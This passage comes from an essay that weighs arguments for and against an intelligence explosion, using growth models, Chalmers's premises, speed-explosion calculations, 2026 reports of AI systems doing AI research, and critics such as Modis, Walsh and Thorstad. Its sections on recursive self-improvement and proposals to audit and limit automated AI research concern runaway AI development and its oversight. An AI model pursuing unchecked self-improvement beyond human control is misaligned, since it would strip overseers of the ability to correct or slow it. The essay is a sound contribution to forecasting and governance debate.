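*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) gives a formula for the date. In a simplified form, where M grows at the rate α2^M and starts from M₀ at time zero, the vertical limit is at

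t* = 1/(α × 2^M₀ × ln 2)

With ten things at the start and a success rate of one in ten thousand, the time is about 14 units. Starting with eleven reduces it to about seven.

Growth in the model still becomes infinite at a finite time even if larger combinations are less likely to succeed. Cortês and colleagues divided the success rate by a constant for every extra component and found that this delayed the blow-up roughly in proportion to the constant. Combining only pairs also produces a hyperbola, because the number of pairs grows with M². If inventors only modified single things, growth would be exponential.

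Obsolescence makes little difference unless it is severe. In one example from Cortês and colleagues, the blow-up takes 85 steps when nothing disappears and 94 when 0.1 per cent of things disappear at each step. At 1 per cent, the system dies out instead. The boundary between these outcomes is 0.5 per cent, and only rates extremely close to it delay the blow-up for long.

In another version, things are often modified on their own but rarely combined. Growth then follows an almost perfect exponential for about 200 steps before it explodes without warning. A defender of the singularity could therefore argue that a century of steady growth doesn't rule out an explosion, but for the same reason, steady growth isn't evidence that one is coming.

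Koppl and colleagues fitted a version of the equation, limited to combinations of at most four goods, to world output from AD 1 to 2015. On their account, people tinkered in the same way for hundreds of thousands of years, and an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere. The fit is only modest evidence, because the model needs values for nine parameters and many other processes produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) applies the equation to atoms and molecules, living species and human tools, so the equation looks less like a theory specific to technology. Koppl and colleagues decline to forecast a technological singularity. They note that a 1960 paper predicted infinite world population in November 2026, and that population growth began to slow within about a decade of the paper.

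### Who tests the combinations?

The adjacent-possible equation does not account for limits on research resources. Cortês and colleagues mention a version in which the number of inventors limits growth, but leave it for later work. Weitzman had already included a limit of this kind in his model, and it changes the outcome.

Suppose that testing each pair in Clancy's example costs $1 million. Round 5 would then cost about $1.6 trillion, less than 8 per cent of US GDP in 2020. Round 6 would cost $153 trillion, more than seven times that GDP. From then on, there are always more promising pairs than anyone can afford to test, so extra combinations no longer speed up progress.

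A simplified formula shows what happens next. Let A be the number of ideas, y the income that each one produces, s the share of income that goes to research, c the cost of a test and p the fraction of tests that succeed. Then

dA/dt = (p × s × y/c) × A

If the quantities in brackets stay constant, growth is exponential. The number of possible combinations no longer appears, which Jones finds "somewhat disappointing and puzzling" in a model about combinations. For Weitzman this was the main point, because in his view growth ultimately depends on how many potential ideas people can turn into usable ones.

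AI can raise this capacity by replacing experiments with calculations, which lowers the cost of a test, or by picking better candidates, which raises the success rate. If AI made tests ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, growth of 2 per cent a year would become 20 per cent, and the doubling time would fall from about 35 years to three and a half. That might well be too fast for people to follow, though it would still be ordinary exponential growth.

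For growth to keep accelerating, tests would have to keep getting cheaper or succeed more often as ideas accumulate. If p/c rose in proportion to A, the formula would become dA/dt = kA², where k is a constant, and A would approach infinity at a finite time.

Agrawal and colleagues examine this condition in their own model. A researcher with access to n ideas can form Z = 2ⁿ combinations and makes discoveries in proportion to (Z^θ − 1)/θ, where θ measures how well the search handles complexity. As θ approaches zero, the expression approaches n × ln 2, so doubling the number of accessible ideas only doubles the number of discoveries. If θ settles at any value above zero, the growth rate eventually rises without bound.

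They assume that θ falls to zero. One reason is that unbounded growth would break any reasonable economic model, which explains the choice of equation but is not evidence about the world. Their other reason is stronger: the number of combinations will eventually overwhelm any AI. Clancy illustrates this with 266 ideas, which already form about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. But an AI system doesn't have to examine every combination. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without trying every way the chain could fold. Whether AI can keep finding such shortcuts as problems become more complex is an empirical question that the model does not settle.

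Even if testing were free, it might not produce runaway growth. Jones supposes that the value of each combination is a random draw from a distribution in which very good ideas are extremely rare, and that people use only the best one found so far. For a simple distribution of this kind, the best of K draws grows in proportion to the logarithm of K. If researchers evaluate all 2^N combinations of N ingredients, the value of the best idea is therefore proportional to N. When N grows exponentially, so does that value, and the combinatorial explosion yields only steady exponential growth. Runaway growth would require either a faster rise in N or a distribution with more exceptional ideas.

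Many tests also take place outside a computer. Oettl gives the example of drug discovery. There are about 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules, and AI can screen billions of them, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug, so the trials are now the bottleneck. His formula for research productivity doesn't account for this. It multiplies together the productivity of four stages: choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a solution and testing it. Taken literally, it implies that AI that designs ten times better makes research ten times more productive, however slow the tests are.

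Better prediction can ease that bottleneck by reducing the demand for testing, or worsen it by increasing that demand. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl show in *Superhuman science* that the effect depends on the type of innovation. If AI weeds out drugs that would have failed, companies need fewer trials for each success. But if it finds many more candidates worth trying, they need more trials in total, and each still takes years.

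## The case from machines that improve machines

In the arguments so far, people do most of the research and computers help them. Another argument starts from the point at which machines can do the research themselves. It only requires engineers to build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, because machines would then make the further progress. Engineers would not have to keep Moore's law going unaided for several more decades.

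The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. Muehlhauser's timeline of early writing on AI, in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes Alan Turing's opinion from 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser traces Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to 1959, several years before the essay that made it famous.

### From one better machine to an explosion

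Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that was better than people at designing machines. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out one step of the reasoning. People designed the first such machine, so if it can improve on any human design, it can improve on itself. Its successor can then do the same.

This shows that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much. In Chalmers's own example of how the process might fade, the first redesign raises intelligence by 10 per cent, the next by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this, and being a better designer does not guarantee them.

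Good also compared his machine with a single person, "any man however clever". But chips come from companies where thousands of engineers build on one another's work, and a machine could outperform each engineer without matching all of them together. Many copies of the machine probably would match them, but then the argument relies on the number of machines as well as their intelligence.

Vinge relied on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would be a comparable leap, and Vinge saw no reason they wouldn't create even more intelligent machines in even less time. The analogy is good evidence that a new kind of mind can speed up progress enormously, but weaker evidence for runaway improvement, because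 people had their advantage over natural selection for tens of thousands of years without using it to build better minds.

Vinge doubted that speed alone would be enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enough to think for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. He called a human-like mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman", and thought a strongly superhuman mind would be profoundly different in ways that were hard to describe.

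### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

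"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so his claim about timing is much weaker than Kurzweil's or Vinge's. Each premise also allows for what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. Premise 2 depends on the method used to create the AI. Programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm, but simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers expects simulated brains would at least help people find a method they could keep improving.

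Premise 3 states Good's argument as a chain in which each machine creates one more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed ratio. This assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial in the argument. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

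In defence of the thesis, Chalmers points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but Turing worked with mathematics that other people had developed, and he needed engineers to build his machines. It also concerns a single gap in ability, whereas the thesis has to hold over many generations of machines, after earlier ones have made the improvements that were easiest to find.

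It does not have to hold for ever, however. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, gains of 10 per cent per generation reach it in 49 generations. It is hard to say what "100 times as intelligent" means, and Chalmers concedes that the argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restates the argument for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. An explosion in programming ability would transform medicine or politics only if the abilities that matter in those fields rose with it, a condition close to premise 4 of the singularity argument.

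Chalmers concluded that people should take the singularity hypothesis very seriously. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people or machines would choose not to bring it about.

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Machines might also think faster without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and quotes a version that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work. When machines as able as people take over the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then run on the faster computers they have designed, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months.

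| Doubling | Speed of the researchers | Time it takes | Total time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 2 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 | 4 | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 8 | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10 | 512 | 34 hours | 34 hours short of 4 years |
| 20 | 524,288 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes short of 4 years |

Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the machines could move to better hardware continuously, without waiting for a full doubling, their speed s would follow

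ds/dt = (ln 2/2)s²

This is a hyperbola with its vertical limit at 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

The calculation is correct, but it treats all the work as thinking. Suppose that a tenth of the original two years, about ten weeks, is spent making and testing the chips, and that this part never speeds up. Each doubling then takes at least ten weeks, so growth approaches an exponential with a doubling time of ten weeks. Speed still increases a millionfold in less than eight years. If manufacturing takes half the original time, ten doublings take 12 years, compared with 20 years for human researchers, and the doubling time never falls below a year. Physical work that never speeds up therefore always prevents speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it prevents very fast growth only if it takes up a large part of the original time.

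Any other minimum duration has the same effect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't reach a vertical limit unless the generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes, rapidly approaches zero. In the table, the twentieth generation has two minutes to design, build and install its successor.

The example also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one takes 50 per cent more work than the last, the infinite series of doublings takes eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years, as it did before the machines took over. If the work grows any faster than that, progress slows down. Whether AI research is above or below this threshold has to be measured.

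### Solomonoff's growing research community

Chalmers credits the speed explosion to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but Solomonoff's model has more researchers rather than faster ones. It also includes what they cost. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is annual spending on machine researchers, in units that would buy one whole extra community at the starting price. Then

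dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Cheaper computing adds researchers faster, and more researchers make computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, so that the original community would double x every four years. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R, and therefore

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because of the c², the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any spending above zero. This takes roughly four and a half years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21 and a half years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

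With R at 0.1, the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold and only about one more to reach a hundred times its original size. If computing had kept doubling every four years, the same spending would have produced a community about four times its original size after 11 years. Most of the growth therefore comes from the feedback, which depends on the earlier assumption of equal effort, that A stays constant.

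Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. At the rate of progress he assumed, 10,000 such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 million in 2025. With spending of $10 million a year from then on, his projection would reach infinity in about 2036. The projection assumed suitable software, which needed a general theory of problem solving that he thought could take one to 50 years to develop.

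Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mark where the equations stop applying, but he considered a hundredfold increase very likely. In his equations, even a community of 100 corresponds to computing about 8,700 times cheaper than at the start, or 13 more doublings. He noted that engineers had kept up the pace only by introducing radically new technologies, and that for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His machines take over the work of continuing Moore's law from people, but they can continue it only as far as physics allows.

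### A trend and a break in the trend

In Kurzweil's account, computers also help to design computers, but they have done so for decades, so his curve already includes their help. Good, Vinge and Solomonoff predict a break in the curve. In Solomonoff's version, computing costs would halve every two years instead of every four once machine researchers equalled the human scientific community.

Evidence against one view therefore need not count against the other. If computing stopped getting cheaper in the 2030s, Kurzweil's case for a singularity in 2045 would be much weaker, but machines might still set off an intelligence explosion by finding better algorithms for existing chips. If machines took over chip design completely and price-performance kept doubling every sixteen months, Kurzweil's trend would hold, but the predicted break in hardware progress would not have happened. Software has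 done many of the intermediate steps of chip design since the early 2000s without any obvious break. This is some evidence about partial automation, but little about what would happen if machines did the remaining steps too.

The two views are partly connected, because people have to build the first machine that can take over the work of improving machines. Like Vinge, Yudkowsky relied on the hardware trend when he estimated in 1996 that a singularity would occur by 2021, but he later stopped endorsing both the date and the argument. Chalmers thinks that software is the main obstacle and that hardware trends are a poor guide to the date. The hardware trend is evidence about when an intelligence explosion might start, but not about whether one machine's improvements would lead to larger ones.

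### Who holds the view in 2026

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urged governments to prepare for that possibility. Its 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered modern neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Those from the companies signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

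They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This is a far more modest claim than infinitely many doublings, and it could hold even if each generation took at least a few weeks. The mechanism resembles Solomonoff's. A summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI explains that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions more. These would help build better systems, which would enlarge the workforce again. Ord observes that models of this kind often describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He treats them as something like a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

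The summary cites Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. It also cites OpenAI's report that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. These figures show that the automation the argument depends on is under way, but not that progress is about to explode. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work. And if people had to do the other 74 per cent at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only about 35 per cent faster.

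Chan and colleagues write that "preliminary evidence" suggests a software-driven explosion is possible, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. They think the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks. But they accept, InfoCom reports, that either obstacle, or a shortage of computing hardware, could slow or prevent the explosion.

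Dario Amodei made a somewhat stronger claim about the present in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also from September 2026. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Even if the loop has started, it may not run away, because the gains could shrink with each round.

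Some forecasters give a date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Chan and colleagues ask for auditors inside the companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI systems do, and ways to limit the speed of progress. Someone who thought an explosion unlikely could reasonably support all of these measures, so signing their paper does not mean predicting an explosion.

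## The case that the singularity is an overextrapolation

Most critics of the singularity accept that computing power has grown exponentially, and some expect machines to surpass people eventually. They dispute what others infer from this growth. Some think it will level off, and some think software will limit progress. Others expect rapid progress but see no reason for it to become a runaway process. These objections are largely independent, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

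### Where an S-curve levels off

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis makes the most general objection. In a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), he argues that nothing real grows exponentially for long. Growth instead follows what he calls a natural law, under which its speed depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room remains:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

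Here X is the size reached so far, M is the ceiling and a is the initial growth rate. While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches M, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth slows to a stop, producing an S-curve. Biologists use this equation for rabbits in a fenced field, and others have used it for epidemics, rumours and the sales of new products.

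Kurzweil agrees that his trends will eventually slow, but expects this to happen long after 2045, so the dispute is about how high the ceiling on growth is. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) tries to estimate the ceiling from Kurzweil's "knee", which it redefines as the moment when growth starts to have a serious effect on society. Once an S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, an exponential with the same start is 15 per cent higher, and people can tell the two apart. A process that still looks exponential must therefore be below that level. But Modis argues that a process below about 10 per cent is still too small to matter much. For example, when Americans had largely replaced horses with cars in the early 1930s, the country had produced about 7 per cent of the oil that his curve predicts it will ever produce. If computing is now at its knee, as Kurzweil believes,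 it can reach only seven to fourteen times its present level.

The lower limit is the weak step in the argument. How much a technology affects society depends on what it can do, not on what fraction of an unknown ceiling it has reached. Modis's own figures for world population show how imprecise the method is. In 2006 he placed the knee at either 8 or 28 per cent of the ceiling, depending on when the population explosion is taken to have begun. His S-curve for the twentieth century levels off at about nine billion people, but the same kind of curve fitted to data since the year 0 levels off at 1.75 trillion.

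Chips have also outgrown Modis's forecast. In 2012 he predicted that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would grow by less than a factor of eight before levelling off. Intel's Poulson chip, the newest on his graph, had 3.1 billion, so the ceiling would be about 25 billion. By 2022 the largest count was 114 billion, according to Harris in *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*. That product joins two pieces of silicon in one package, but even one of them has more than twice the predicted maximum. Modis is surely right that the growth must end, but he could learn little about when from the shape of the curve.

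### What guarantees the next link?

Kurzweil answers the S-curve argument with his succession of paradigms. If each new method multiplies computing power a thousandfold in 20 years and the next method then takes over, power doubles every two years overall, even though every method levels off.

Modis answers that such chains also level off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Both chains formed a larger S-curve and then ended. In his model, the links last longest around the middle of the larger curve and get shorter towards its end. Windows XP was Microsoft's longest-lived operating system, and its two successors lasted little more than half as long, so Modis concluded that Windows technology was between 69 and 80 per cent exhausted. He therefore argues that the shortening intervals Kurzweil takes as a sign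 of acceleration may be a sign of exhaustion.

But his model can't distinguish the two without further information. A link that lasts 41 per cent as long as the longest one could belong to a chain that is 20 per cent complete or to one that is 80 per cent complete. His examples also have obvious limits, since there are only so many stable elements and only so many Italian towns worth connecting. Computing has physical limits too, but they are much further away, and nobody knows how close to them engineers can get.

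Still, the curve does not guarantee that the next paradigm will continue the trend. If the next three paradigms took 20, 40 and 80 years to deliver a thousandfold gain each, the doubling time would rise from two years to four and then eight, yet the twentieth-century data would look the same. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) observed that chip makers were nervously wondering whether nanotechnology could extend Moore's law, while believers in the singularity took it for granted. Both he and Modis deny premise 1, at least over the decades that Kurzweil needs. Answering them requires examining the candidate technologies and their costs, because another chart of the past will not settle the question.

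Modis also has an explanation for the upward bend in Kurzweil's price-performance chart. Price-performance is one quantity divided by another: the speed of a processor, which rises along an S-curve, and its price, which falls along one. Depending on how the two line up, the ratio can grow faster than an exponential for a while or more slowly. On this account the bend would be temporary, which fits the nearly straight line in Kurzweil's 2024 book, though it doesn't prove the explanation. (Kurzweil's dispute with the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, over whether the chip data fit an exponential at all, is a separate matter.)

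Nordmann's other complaint, which concerns premise 4, is that people apply the curve for chips to other fields. He calls this extrapolating an extrapolation. For example, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain link in 2002, and 40 by 2006. Enthusiasts inferred that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that overcoming this would require far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

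His argument has held up better than his example. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had communicated at 62 words a minute, about two fifths of the speed of conversation, through electrodes in her brain. Neural networks decoded the signals, so computing did help. But although the field made great progress, it did not follow the trend from 2002 to 2006, which would have taken the rate to 1.4 million bits a minute by 2020, far beyond speech.

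### Milestones and memory

Modis had particular reason to distrust Kurzweil's chart of evolutionary milestones, because Kurzweil had taken the data from him. The fifteen lists on the chart are less independent than they appear. One consisted of Modis's own guesses. A Nobel laureate had supplied another without dates, so Modis added them. Another came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. The fifteenth was the average of thirteen of the others, but Kurzweil counted it as a further source. Only one list, by the astronomer Carl Sagan, ran from the Big Bang to the present with its own dates.

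Even independent compilers could share a bias towards recent events, and this bias can produce an apparent acceleration by itself. Suppose that ten important events happen every year and that this rate never changes. Suppose also that people gradually forget them, so that an event from *a* years ago has a chance of 1/*a* of getting onto a list. The expected list then looks like this:

| Years ago | Events that happened | Events on the list | Average gap between listed events |
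|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 100 | 7 | 1.4 years |
| 100–200 | 1,000 | 7 | 14 years |
| 1,000–2,000 | 10,000 | 7 | 140 years |
| 10,000–20,000 | 100,000 | 7 | 1,400 years |

Kurzweil's chart plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Plotted this way, these invented data form a straight line that falls steadily towards the present, although nothing has sped up. Someone who compiled the list in 1900 would have found the same line falling towards 1900.

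The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* that to people on an exponential curve, the explosive growth always seems to be just ahead. Kurzweil replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see. This doesn't fully answer Kelly, because the limit of what people can foresee moves forward as time passes.

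Modis suggested that a memory bias toward recent events might have affected his own data, after someone told him he should have listed Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed. The choice of milestones strongly affects his results because his method treats them all as equally important and calculates the change each one brings as its importance divided by the time until the next. Adding a minor recent event therefore shortens a gap and makes change appear to speed up.

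Different lists can even support opposite conclusions. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress than his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and lived to see the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. One reader replied with a list of about a hundred changes since 1957, from pocket calculators to magnetic resonance imaging.

However, forgetting can't explain the whole pattern. The fossil record indicates that life remained single-celled for most of its history, which doesn't depend on human memory. The growth of world population and the fall in the price of a calculation can also be measured without choosing milestones. The objection greatly weakens Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade, but it leaves open whether progress has sped up at all.

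Modis tested the two curves by extending them. The exponential he fitted to the milestones put the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. Milestones did not arrive at the exponential's rate, so that fit has failed. But Modis also wrote in 2012 that there was still no obvious candidate for the next milestone. That autumn, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the current wave of AI. Many people who compile lists of milestones would now include it, two decades before the S-curve's date for the next one.

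### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves focused less on hardware. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011), they argue that a singularity by 2045 would need software as capable as the human mind, and that faster chips alone do not produce it. Their reason for rejecting premise 2 is a version of the claim that premise 3 is false.

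AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* separates three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three would take too long. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, which Allen and Greaves call the "complexity brake". Progress also depends on insights that do not arrive on schedule. Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, they argued, because it requires knowing how the parts work together as well as copying the structure, just as simulating a bird's flight requires more than a complete diagram of its anatomy.

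Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that Allen and Greaves had mistaken the complexity of the finished brain for the complexity of its design. The human genome, once compressed, takes up about 50 million bytes, and he attributed roughly half of that to the brain. The brain's connections contain vastly more information, so most of that information must arise as the brain grows and learns. He had made the same case a decade earlier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, writing that nobody would program human intelligence "link by link". Engineers would need to copy a fairly simple design and then let it learn.

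The biologist PZ Myers had already attacked this use of the genome in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). A growing organism keeps adding information as its cells interact with each other and their surroundings, so the size of the starting instructions doesn't limit the complexity of the result. Myers pointed out that you can't tell how complex the software on an Intel processor will be by counting its transistors. This is a good objection to the hope of reading the brain's design from the genome, but a weaker one to Kurzweil's claim that a small design plus a great deal of learning can produce intelligence.

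Large neural networks have since provided another test of that claim. A few hundred lines of code can define a language model, a network that learns by predicting text, but the learned part is far larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, consists of 175 billion numbers learned in training rather than chosen by people. Such systems now hold conversations, write software and help with research, although their makers only partly understand how they work.

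Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong to treat deep scientific understanding of cognition as a precondition for software of this kind. Cannon made this point within days of their article in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), although he expected people to get around the problem by scanning systems they didn't understand. Software has also followed hardware more closely than Allen and Greaves expected, since networks have generally become more capable when trained with more computing power. Premise 2 is much stronger than it was in 2011.

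Kurzweil was right about learning, but he expected the methods to come largely from brain scans. Engineers instead found them mostly by experimenting with networks that resemble brains only loosely. Those experiments also needed huge collections of human writing and rapidly rising budgets, neither of which follows from cheaper chips. The complexity brake may still apply to later advances if each needs far more computing or research than the one before.

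### Why a faster dog still can't play chess

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but without a runaway increase in intelligence. His best-known argument adapts Vinge's remark about a dog whose mind is sped up. Walsh writes that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. Intelligence also depends on things such as years of experience, and it isn't clear that a higher clock speed can replace them.

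This is a good argument against inferring intelligence from processor speed, and so against premise 2 in its crudest form. It is weaker against the speed explosion that Chalmers discussed, which begins with machines that can already do a researcher's work. Unlike a dog, which can't play chess at any speed, a machine as able as a human engineer could do at least the engineer's thinking sooner. Speed can sometimes replace years of experience too. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, played against itself for a few hours and then beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world. It could gain experience this quickly because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, but experience of hospitals or factories is much harder to speed up.

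Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a special point at which progress takes off. He describes it as one region on a spectrum that includes cockroaches and mice, and suggests that people may not be clever enough to build a machine that starts an intelligence explosion. A defender of the singularity can accept most of this. People currently do AI research, so a machine that matches them at it can enlarge the research workforce. That is a reason to expect change around the human level even if human intelligence isn't inherently special, but it doesn't show that the change would be explosive.

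Another argument, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. Deep learning had greatly improved speech and image recognition, but people, not those systems, had improved deep learning itself. Humans show the same difference, since they can learn a particular skill quite quickly, but average intelligence test scores rose only slowly over the twentieth century.

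But AI research is itself a collection of tasks, including writing code, running experiments and reading the results. A system that learns these tasks can help to improve learning algorithms even if it can't directly make itself more intelligent. If Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI systems now do are roughly right, the division between performing tasks and improving AI is already breaking down. Walsh also argues that help with research need not lead to ever larger gains. He suspects that returns will diminish, that the difficulty of some problems will outgrow any increase in computing power, and that intelligence may have limits. He compares such limits to the apparent human limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships, but admits that nobody knows whether human intelligence is anywhere near a limit.

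### How much evidence an explosion needs

According to Harris, the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats the hypothesis as a claim about speed: AI will become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent person within years or months at most. Thorstad thinks that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence and that people should consider it unlikely until they have that evidence, though he does not claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

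His reasons for doubt mostly concern premise 3. The easiest discoveries come first, so later ones take more work. AI also depends on many components, including search methods, processors and storage, and the slowest to improve can hold back the rest. Money, energy and physical space set further limits. These reasons don't rule out an explosion, but each makes it less likely that growth will keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement.

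Thorstad then turns to the arguments in favour, objecting that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person covers only a single case and confuses intelligence with the ability to design things. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design the first computer.

The other main argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom assumed that a roughly constant amount of design effort had doubled the capacity of computing systems every 18 months. If that were true, machines that put in more effort as they improved would keep shortening the doubling time, as in the speed explosion. Thorstad replies that the effort grew, since chip companies spent vastly more on research to keep Moore's law going. By one leading estimate, the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

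Bostrom's argument fails as he stated it, but an eighteenfold fall is small compared with the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. With a doubling every two years, that number grew about three-million-fold over the same period. If research effort could rise in proportion to computing power, it would easily outpace an eighteenfold increase in difficulty. The disagreement is therefore about how much useful research people can get from a given increase in computing power.

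How much evidence the claim needs also depends on the version. It is fair to demand extraordinary evidence from someone who predicts an explosion within months, but the slower explosion that Chalmers had in mind and the more modest one that Chan and colleagues describe need less. Thorstad's argument is persuasive against anyone who treats the explosion as the default.

### Fast progress that does not run away

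One view between the singularity and stagnation is that computing will keep changing the world without setting off an explosion. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, defended a version of it in a series of blog posts around the start of 2018. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published by Princeton's CITP, he rejected the idea of literally infinite growth. In his next post, he compared slow exponential growth to a savings account earning 1 per cent interest, which does not suddenly make its owner rich.

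Moore's law is a harder case, because computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold. Felten thought this growth had mattered a great deal but had not changed the nature of human existence. He argued that people don't value computing for its own sake, and that turning it into better health or greater happiness brings sharply diminishing returns. He therefore doubts premise 4 as well as premise 2. The economist John Quiggin has also questioned how much cheap computing benefits the rest of the economy.

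Felten's main evidence comes from chess. Players have Elo ratings, and a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent. The ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while both computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially. Research by Thompson and colleagues, which Harris cites in support of Thorstad, found the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of oil reservoirs.

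Felten then asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. In that case the speed of progress would rise only with the logarithm of the machine's intelligence:

dI/dt = k ln I

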